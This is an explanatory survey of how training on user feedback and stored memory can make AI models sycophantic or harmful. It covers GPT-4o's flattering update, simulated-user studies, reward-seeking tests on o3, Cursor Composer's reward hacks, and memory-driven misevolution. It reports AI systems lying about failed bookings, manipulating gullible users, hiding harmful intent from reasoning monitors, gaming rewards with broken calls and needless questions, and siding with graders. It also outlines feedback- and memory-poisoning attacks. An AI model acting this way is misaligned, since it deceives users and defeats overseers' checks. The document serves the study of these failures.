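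Two small changes can have the same effect as one large one. Suppose the developer gives votes and a new score for warmth a weight of 20 per cent each, and the warmth score also rates the candid answer 0.5 and the other 0.9. The candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66 with either signal alone but loses by 0.68 to 0.72 with both. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have contributed to the model's sycophancy.

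The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting flattery because it measured thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. If people rate flattering answers more highly, a more flattering model will receive more reward in training and do better in the test.

### How much were the votes to blame?

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account three days later said the votes were "likely amplifying" the shift, and that users' stored memories could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite, reporting that teams inside the company identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares versions trained with and without the new reward, which would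 be the best way to determine whether it caused the shift.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. The company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The reward that OpenAI says it added in April can't explain the March model's flattery, although OpenAI may already have been using votes in other ways.

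Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training a model on a reward makes it more sycophantic when sycophantic answers are more common among its high-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, if a model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers but in 35 per cent of its highest-scoring ones, pushing it towards high scores will make it flatter more. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) finds that sycophancy seems to arise mainly earlier, in pretraining and in the training on example answers that follows it. The evidence about pretraining is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found sycophancy in models that had only been pretrained, but that the result did not hold for OpenAI's models.

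These findings can be partly reconciled, because votes can only reward flattery the model already produces. A model may learn to flatter from text and example answers, and a reward based on votes may then strengthen the habit. OpenAI's word "amplifying" fits this explanation.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also objects that blaming users' preferences distracts from developers' decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI decided how much weight to give users' votes.

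### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, and outsiders can't repeat it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of feedback by training language models on the approval of simulated users. They built four settings in which they expected trouble:

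- **Therapy talk:** a user wants support for something harmful, such as going back to heroin.
- **Booking assistance:** a user asks for a reservation, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error.
- **Action advice:** a user is unsure whether to do something risky, and their later ratings depend on how it goes.
- **Political questions:** a user reveals a political opinion while asking about it.

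The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each conversation from that user's point of view on a ten-point scale. In each round, the researchers simulated thousands of conversations. They labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, then trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, the method used in most of the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. The updated chatbot produced the next round's conversations.

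If a round had 16,000 conversations, the researchers would train on only the 1,000 rated highest and the 1,000 rated lowest. This imitates the feedback of real users, who mostly vote when an answer is especially good or bad. It also lets small differences build up. If slightly more indulgent answers get slightly better ratings, more of them end up in the top sixteenth. The next version of the model then writes more such answers, and a few of those are even more indulgent.

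The original model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and the behaviour grew more extreme with further rounds. It told a chef with a history of addiction that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. When a user asked whether political change sometimes needs violence, it praised Stalin.

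In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to say it had reserved a table when the booking tool had returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, so they gave the lie a good rating. They would find out only at the restaurant, after the rating was already in the training data. OpenAI described a milder version of this problem when it admitted it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

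The simulated users are the study's main weakness. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users approve of bad answers, so the results can't show how often real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that some real users reward flattery or fail to notice a lie, and cite a separate study in which training on people's judgements made a model better at misleading them. They also tested Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by current standards.

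### Harming one user in fifty

Most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take heroin. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with a mix of simulated users. Some, whom they call gameable, approved of harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the chatbot received a short memory about the user, like those ChatGPT keeps. These memories described gameable users as gullible and the others as independent.

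Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and to behave badly almost exclusively with them. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a user called Mateo, one independent and one gullible. In both versions, Mateo had shouted at his assistant in the kitchen and snapped at his wife, and he sent the same message asking for help with his anger. The chatbot praised the independent Mateo for admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible Mateo that his staff and family were weak, and that his wife needed to be more submissive.

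The chatbot treats the two Mateos differently because that earns the most reward. It would lose the approval of 98 per cent of users if it encouraged everyone, and of the other 2 per cent if it gave everyone good advice. A chatbot trained on paid labellers' ratings usually can't tailor its answers this way, because it has no information about the person who will rate them.

The chatbot treated gameable users almost equally badly whatever their share of all users. Similarly, in the findings on deliberate false votes, the number of examples seemed to matter more than their proportion. A company with hundreds of millions of users would collect a great many examples from 2 per cent of them.

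The memory made the groups easy to tell apart, but the chatbot could also use less obvious cues. In further tests with equal numbers of gameable and other users, it learned similar behaviour from arbitrary traits and from subtle differences in the first message. When the first messages did not distinguish the groups, it could use the user's second message. Some of these versions were slightly harder for it to learn.

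### Why average scores miss it

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful advice in 80 per cent of its conversations with gameable users and in none of its conversations with other users. If 2 per cent of users are gameable, 1.6 per cent of all conversations contain harmful advice. Someone who read 100 random conversations would probably find one or two harmful ones and might dismiss them as accidents. A standard benchmark could miss the problem entirely, because its questions don't come from users whom the chatbot's memory describes as gullible.

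Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
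| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that harmed only gullible users and the one that talked people into risky decisions both scored slightly better on the benchmarks than the original model. The booking model lied about reservations, but its scores didn't change, probably because none of the benchmarks tests for that kind of lie.

A developer could instead have another language model read conversations like those used in training and look for harm. This worked fairly well for the therapy and political settings, where the harm was obvious, but less well for the other two. Outsiders would struggle to run this check because they don't know what the training conversations looked like.

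The chatbot's written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. When the researchers gave it a private space to think before answering, it sometimes wrote about exploiting the user. More often it rationalized the harmful advice as good for them. In one case the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine, and the chatbot concluded that the doctors were wrong. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would miss reasoning like this.

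Real chatbots also serve small groups of vulnerable people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such a small share would barely affect the results of an A/B test, but it would be about 560,000 people. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases don't establish that training on votes caused the crises or taught ChatGPT to treat vulnerable users differently.

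### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix existing safety data into every round of training. This reduced the harm slightly in some settings, but had little effect even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. In the therapy setting, it lowered the chatbot's score on a benchmark for sycophantic answers from 0.21 to 0.06, well below the original model's 0.14. The chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on the benchmark would have wrongly concluded that the safety data had worked.

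The second was a filter in which a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and vetoed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written list of principles and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried training on the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm and generally worked better than the safety data, but no version was best in every case, and combining the better ones didn't add their benefits together.

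In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming bookings it hadn't made, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed and suggested trying a shorter film first, so the user might never learn that the booking had failed. The same advice could be reasonable in another conversation, which makes this behaviour hard for a filter to recognise.

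In the booking and action-advice settings, the filter let too many manipulative conversations through. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to write harmful answers, seemingly from the conversations that remained. If users consistently prefer a mildly indulgent answer to a firm one, training can make the chatbot more indulgent than any example it has seen. The developer would then have to check which kind of answer the ratings favor, as well as whether each answer is acceptable by itself.

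### Does more training make models side with the grader?

A chatbot that flatters people may have a habit that training rewarded, or it may have learned more generally to work out what earns reward and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They distinguish it from reward hacking because a model can cheat out of habit without knowing how its work is scored, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as good behaviour earns the most reward.

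Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader (the program or model that scores the answers) rewards what the developer wants. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that the two favoured different things. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader favoured one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. For example, if 70 per cent of the first copy's programs use the style favoured by the grader in its documents, and 30 per cent of the second copy's programs use that same style, the gap in the grader's favour is 40 percentage points.

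The team applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, preferences changed much less between versions, so better absorption of the documents is unlikely to explain the shift toward the grader.

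The researchers then gave the model a choice that tested its honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but couldn't finish the job without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
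| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look safer. A second task that pressured the model to falsify reports gave a similar result.

Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more. In short Python tasks, learning to cheat raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

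The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, warns that the evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. The grader was also a program that checked code rather than people voting. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-4o was trying to win thumbs up, but they give developers a reason to doubt a model's good behaviour on tests that resemble its training.

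### What OpenAI has changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that by August 2025 the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of whether ChatGPT is useful in the long run. It gives no details of the change and doesn't say how much weight the votes now have. The company still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, although users in the A/B test had also returned more often to the flattering version.

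To train GPT-5, released the same month, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. If the test and the training used similar scoring, some of this improvement was to be expected, and a reward-seeking model might do well on the test without being less sycophantic elsewhere. Early A/B tests in real conversations provide better evidence. In those tests, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users.

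OpenAI has continued to learn from its users. The GPT-5 system had a router that chose which model should answer each question, and OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as which responses people preferred and when they switched models.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the update reduced responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted by 65 to 80 per cent, and introduces a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Tests like this are better suited to the problem that Williams and colleagues found, because they measure the chatbot's behaviour with people who might be vulnerable instead of averaging over everyone. But OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. That same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer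 version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

### What an attacker could gain

In April 2025, honest users were already voting for flattery, so an attacker who wanted ChatGPT to flatter everyone would have had little to do. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and false votes would have added almost nothing to theirs. The flattery was also so conspicuous that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days.

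An attacker with a narrower aim can take advantage of what honest users already like. In the restaurant example, suppose the friend who owns it wants the flattering answer to win and has fake accounts vote down the candid one. If votes have a weight of 20 per cent, the candid answer's approval must fall from 50 to 10 per cent before the two answers tie, which takes four false votes for every honest one. At a weight of 30 per cent, approval has to fall only to 43 per cent, which takes about two false votes for every thirteen honest ones. Above a weight of one third, the owner needs no false votes. The number of false votes an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on a weight that the developer chooses and the attacker can't see.

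Users' honest preferences can also work against an attacker. If 90 per cent of users liked the candid answer and only half liked the flattering one, giving votes more weight would increase the candid answer's lead. An attacker promoting a claim that most people find unpleasant or can easily check would get no help from these preferences.

Targeting might be more useful to an attacker. Someone could open accounts, let the chatbot remember that each belongs to a new parent, and vote up answers that recommend a particular supplement. If the company trained the model on the memories along with the votes, the model might learn to recommend the supplement mainly to new parents, and tests on ordinary users would miss it. Williams and colleagues list malicious votes as one possible source of bad feedback, but they didn't test an attack like this. The attacker couldn't target a particular stranger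 unless that person had a recognisable trait that few others shared.

A developer who finds fake accounts after a bad update can check whether they caused the problem by retraining the model without those accounts' votes. If the retrained model still flatters people, the developer will have to change how much the remaining votes count.

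## A coding agent retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent, called Composer, that writes and changes programs at the user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether SpaceX still retrains the agent this way.

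### From a user's reaction to a new version

Cursor first tried live training on Tab, its autocomplete feature. With Composer, the editor records what users do after the agent acts, and Cursor's servers turn these records into rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't list all the signals, but part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. Feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit.

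Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from conversations with the current version. The training program calculates the rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

Developers mostly train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on copies of software projects. They can simulate a computer fairly easily but not the person instructing the agent, and live training avoids having to guess how that person would react. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward there. Live training avoids this problem too, but the same ability could weaken Cursor's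 checks before release if the model can also recognise a test suite.

Cursor reported these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The first two improvements are small, and Cursor published neither the starting rates nor the number of users. If the percentages are relative and users had previously kept 70 per cent of edits, they would now keep 71.6 per cent. The test may also have the same weakness as OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o. If the training rewards edits that users keep, a rise in the share they keep shows that the training worked, but not necessarily that the code is better.

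### Why the data has to be fresh

Short cycles let Cursor train each version on conversations that the same version, or nearly the same one, produced. Researchers call such data on-policy.

Suppose an old version of the agent wrote tests before changing a program in 10 per cent of tasks, and the current version does so in 40 per cent. To make the old data represent the current version, the training program would have to give four times the weight to each task in which the agent wrote tests first. A few unusual conversations could then have a large effect, and users' reactions are already so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

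Old data can also make the agent overdo a good habit. If users liked it when the old version wrote tests, training on its data will keep rewarding more tests, even if the current version already writes too many. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data makes this kind of over-optimisation more likely.

Using fresh data gives some protection against false feedback, because Cursor soon switches to training on conversations with a newer version of the model. However, any damage already done to the weights remains.

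### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

For example, if a success is scored 1, a failure is scored −1 and the agent succeeds at a hard task one time in five, genuine attempts average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls got no penalty because Cursor discarded those examples, so they would become more common as genuine attempts became rarer. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples.

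In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk. The table compares two invented reward functions, one of which would have this effect. A question earns 0 under both.

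| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward if a kept edit earns 1 and a rejected one −1 | Average reward if a kept edit earns 0 and a rejected one −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 60% | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.1 |

With the rewards in the middle column, asking is better than editing only when the user would probably reject the edit. With those in the last column, asking is always better, even when the edit is almost certain to be right. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Simply punishing questions would have risked the opposite problem, an agent that edits before the user's intent is clear.

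### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data and converts it into rewards. But they argue it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

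This argument fits both of Cursor's examples, since people who ask for a change and get a broken command or an unnecessary question will probably be annoyed. However, Cursor says it caught the fall in edits through monitoring, not complaints, and monitoring works in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes). In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of an outside library. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both workarounds without involving any users.

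Cursor's argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, but users can react only to what they notice. Suppose an agent has to connect a program to a test server that has an invalid security certificate. The connection will fail until the user fixes the server, unless the agent switches off the certificate check. Users might keep the agent's code 80 per cent of the time when the check is on and 97 per cent when it is off, so training would favour switching it off. The harm might appear only months later, when someone intercepts the program's data. Honest users could therefore accidentally teach a model the kind of flaw that an attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* had to cast false votes to teach.

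Cursor could run a security scanner on every edit and count a serious flaw as a failure. This would catch known flaws that users miss, although the model might then learn to write flaws that the scanner misses too.

Feedback from coordinated accounts would be harder still to recognise. If the maker of a software package wanted Composer to recommend it, the maker's accounts could ask for programs that use the package, then keep every edit and never complain, so they would look to Cursor like satisfied customers. Because these accounts supply the instructions and the project files, they could get the agent to write almost any code they wanted to reward. Other users might object if Composer started adding a bad package to their projects, but few would complain about one that worked and contained a hidden flaw.

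As with false votes on a chatbot, such accounts would have the most influence where few honest users work with similar packages. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss deliberate poisoning, and neither does Cursor in its later announcement of Composer 2.5.

### Whose feedback Cursor can use

Users can opt out of providing training data by turning on Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may train its models on prompts, code and actions in the editor, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and that administrators can prevent members from turning it off. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, shows that a July 2026 revision kept the basic rule.

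More than half of Cursor's users had Privacy Mode on, according to the company's security page, as quoted in the user forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If so, Composer would have been learning from a minority of users, among whom people from large companies were probably underrepresented.

Users who opt out by turning on Privacy Mode protect their code but also remove their honest feedback, while attackers can leave it off. Suppose there are 100,000 honest users and 1,000 fake accounts, all equally active, so that about 1 per cent of accounts are fake. If 60 per cent of the honest users opt out, the fake accounts become 2.4 per cent of those whose feedback Cursor can use.

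An intruder might also tamper with honest users' records. In November 2026, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reported that an attacker had used a key exposed by Fireworks, a supplier, to copy records of agent sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training. The store was read-only, so the attacker could not have used the key to poison the data. A stolen key that allowed changes to data awaiting training would be more dangerous.

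The same attacker put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor did not report any false feedback from the extension. But malicious software inside an editor could, in principle, keep or undo edits in a real user's name. This would let an attacker change other people's feedback, which the most efficient attacks on bandits require.

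### Five hours to inspect a version

A new version every five hours is about 34 a week. People can't study each one for long, so release decisions have to depend heavily on automatic tests. As with spam filters, a fixed test set covers only the problems its makers thought of. Comparing each version with the one before also becomes less useful, because they differ so little.

Suppose 1 per cent of Composer's programs contain a certain flaw, and each release makes the flaw 2 per cent more common. The next version would have it in 1.02 per cent of programs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, Cursor would have to check about 3.9 million programs from each version. After a week of such releases, the flaw would appear in almost 2 per cent of programs. Cursor could detect that increase by checking only about 2,500 programs from the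 latest version and 2,500 from the version a week earlier.

Frequent updates also let Cursor repair mistakes quickly. Once it finds an error in its reward function, it can release a version trained with the corrected function the same day. Repairs are harder if the company discovers the problem late. A week after the first bad update, it has built about 34 versions on top of it, and going back to the version before that update would also lose the week's improvements.

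Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on tasks that run for hours in the background. Users will judge a finished result instead of one edit at a time. This may help them notice when the parts of a program don't work together, but a single false reaction would apply to much more of the agent's work.

### Learning from every reply

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's computer, while people use it. A judge model looks at what happened after each of the agent's actions, such as the user's reply or the output of a command. It scores the action several times as +1, 0 or −1, and the majority score becomes the reward.

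Some replies also contain a correction, for example that the agent should have checked a file first. The judge turns the correction into a short hint. The training program adds the hint to the original request, calculates how the same model would have answered with it, and moves the model towards that answer. The program also limits how much a hint can change the probability of any one token. Wang and colleagues added this limit to keep training stable, but it could also reduce the effect of a single malicious correction.

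The researchers tested the system on three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The program updated the model after every 16 samples. The model counted as having learned a user's preference when, in three sessions in a row, its first response suited the user before the user had stated the preference in that session. Models trained separately for each user needed 15.0 sessions on average, and a model shared by all three needed 10.3. The shared model probably received more data in total, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers suspect that the three preferences are connected, so that learning one helps with the others.

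*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains an agent while it is in use, which a developer can connect to an existing agent with one line of code. The service stores the agent's conversations, trains on them in the background, and loads the updates while the agent is running. Each update changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, so an operator who finds a problem can remove the adapter and still have the original model.

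In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to follow several complicated rules while another model, playing a hostile user, tried to make it break them. The attacker adapted as the model improved. Before training, the model followed the rules in 27.2 per cent of cases. After 100 scenarios, the best training method had raised this to 75.2 per cent. With examples from earlier conversations in the prompt but no training, the model followed the rules in only 24.1 per cent of cases.

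The model learned from attempts to manipulate it and became harder to manipulate. But a separate verifier checked whether it had followed the rules, and the attacker couldn't change the result. Fallah and colleagues hope to replace the verifier with signals from the agent's surroundings, including the judgements of language models. That would make the service easier to use, but an attacker might be able to influence the reward as well as the conversation.

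CLaaS also reuses old conversations, which makes better use of scarce data. With one of the training methods, keeping each conversation for up to 25 updates improved the results, but keeping it longer made training unstable. With the best method, training remained stable when conversations were kept for 50 updates. A conversation with a false reward could therefore affect training several times before the service discarded it.

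### One owner or many users

When a model learns only from its owner, strangers can't use fake accounts to give it feedback, and any damage is limited to that owner's agent. But one owner supplies so little data that each sample has a large influence. In a batch of 16, one false sample makes up about 6 per cent of the data.

Outsiders can still influence such a model through the material it reads. If a web page contains text that looks like confirmation of a successful task, OpenClaw-RL's judge might reward the action that led the agent there. The page could also contain a false correction, which the judge could turn into a hint. Wang and colleagues did not test these attacks. Outsiders can also manipulate the agent through its stored memories, even if nobody retrains the model.

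A model shared by all users, like Composer, gets much more feedback from honest users on common tasks, and its developer can look for accounts that behave differently from the rest. However, anyone who can open an account can try to influence the model, and any change they cause reaches every user.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Outsiders would have less influence over such a version, but a dishonest employee would have more. To get its own version, an organisation that uses Privacy Mode would have to let Cursor train on its data.

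### Slower updates in regulated fields

Makers of medical software can't usually change a product every few hours. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device generally requires a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers avoid repeated reviews by having the FDA assess a predetermined change control plan in advance.

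Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer's plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. For example, a plan for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might permit retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that each new version finds at least as many strokes in a separate test set. It wouldn't permit the manufacturer to use the software to look for tumours.

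Such a plan gives inspectors time to ask who supplies the feedback and how someone might falsify it, but it can also delay repairs. If Cursor had needed a plan for Composer, its changes to the reward function might have fallen outside that plan and required a new review, while users kept getting needless questions.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Similar to the FDA's approach, Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment for changes that providers planned and documented at the first one.

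These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws. General coding help isn't on the list, so Article 15 would not normally apply to an agent like Composer. The article could apply to recruitment software that a company wrote with the agent's help, and the company would then have to find any flaws the agent had learned to put there.

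## Agents that learn by storing experience

An agent with stored memory can change its behaviour while its model's weights stay the same, because the model reads records of past tasks before it starts a new one. Suppose an online shop uses such an agent to answer customers. After each conversation, the agent's program stores the request, what the agent did and the customer's rating. When a new request arrives, the program searches for the most similar past requests and adds their records to the prompt. Some agents also store general rules drawn from their records, or small programs they can run again.

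In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, even if that answer was wrong. One of their agents wrote code to answer questions about hospital records. With a fixed set of 100 correct examples, it got 17 per cent of the questions right. Storing everything it did lowered this to 13 per cent, while storing only its correct answers raised it to 39 per cent.

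### How one false success multiplies

Suppose the shop doesn't give refunds after 30 days, and its staff have written nine example records in which the agent politely refuses a late request. A false record can then spread in four steps:

1. **Writing:** the agent wrongly refunds one late request, and the pleased customer gives it five stars. The program stores this as a success.
2. **Retrieval:** another customer asks for a late refund, and the program finds the false record because the requests are similar.
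3. **Repetition:** the agent copies the record and pays.
4. **Reinforcement:** the second customer also gives five stars, so the store now holds two false records.

To see how fast this can happen, suppose the agent picks one of its records on late refunds at random and copies it, and the program stores only highly rated conversations. Customers rate refunds highly and refusals badly.

| False records | Chance of a wrong refund | Average wait for the next one |
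|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 10 requests |
| 2 of 11 | 18% | 5.5 requests |
| 5 of 14 | 36% | 2.8 requests |
| 10 of 19 | 53% | 1.9 requests |

The agent gets from the first row to the last after about 34 late requests on average. If the original false record were deleted at that point, 9 of the remaining 18 records would still be false, so the agent would still pay half the time.

The ratings cause this growth. If customers rated refusals just as highly, the program would store those too, and the expected share of false records would stay at 10 per cent.

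A similar cycle can occur with rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call it error reproduction. If the agent has inferred that late refunds are fine, deleting that rule doesn't change the records of refunds it paid while following it, and the agent may later infer the same rule from those records. The researchers found links between earlier and later faulty rules that fit this explanation but don't prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

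### Decline without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls it misevolution when an agent's attempts to improve itself make it harmful. The paper studies four ways this can happen: the agent retrains on data it generates, stores experience, makes or adopts tools, or rearranges the steps of its work.

For the memory route, the researchers used a coding agent that ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had helped. Nobody put anything malicious into its memory. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs, with those strategies in its prompt. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

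The table compares this with two of the other routes. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests or malicious tools that the agents refused.

| Route | Before | After | After a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Rearranged workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Outside tools with hidden malicious code (best model) | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

In the memory experiment, the warning that told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself restored just over a quarter of the lost refusals. The workflow became less safe because the step that picked the best of three answers tended to pick the most detailed, which could also be the most harmful. Retraining reduced safety gradually. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

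Agents have learned reward hacking from stored ratings. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. They then gave the agent a new case where the shortcut would do harm. In one, a medical agent had records of good ratings for recommending reassurance and breathing exercises, and it gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. Seven leading models of the time behaved harmfully in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with the histories, and in none without them. A warning reduced the average to 51.4 per cent. Because the researchers wrote the histories to encourage the shortcut, these rates don't show how often real records would mislead an agent.

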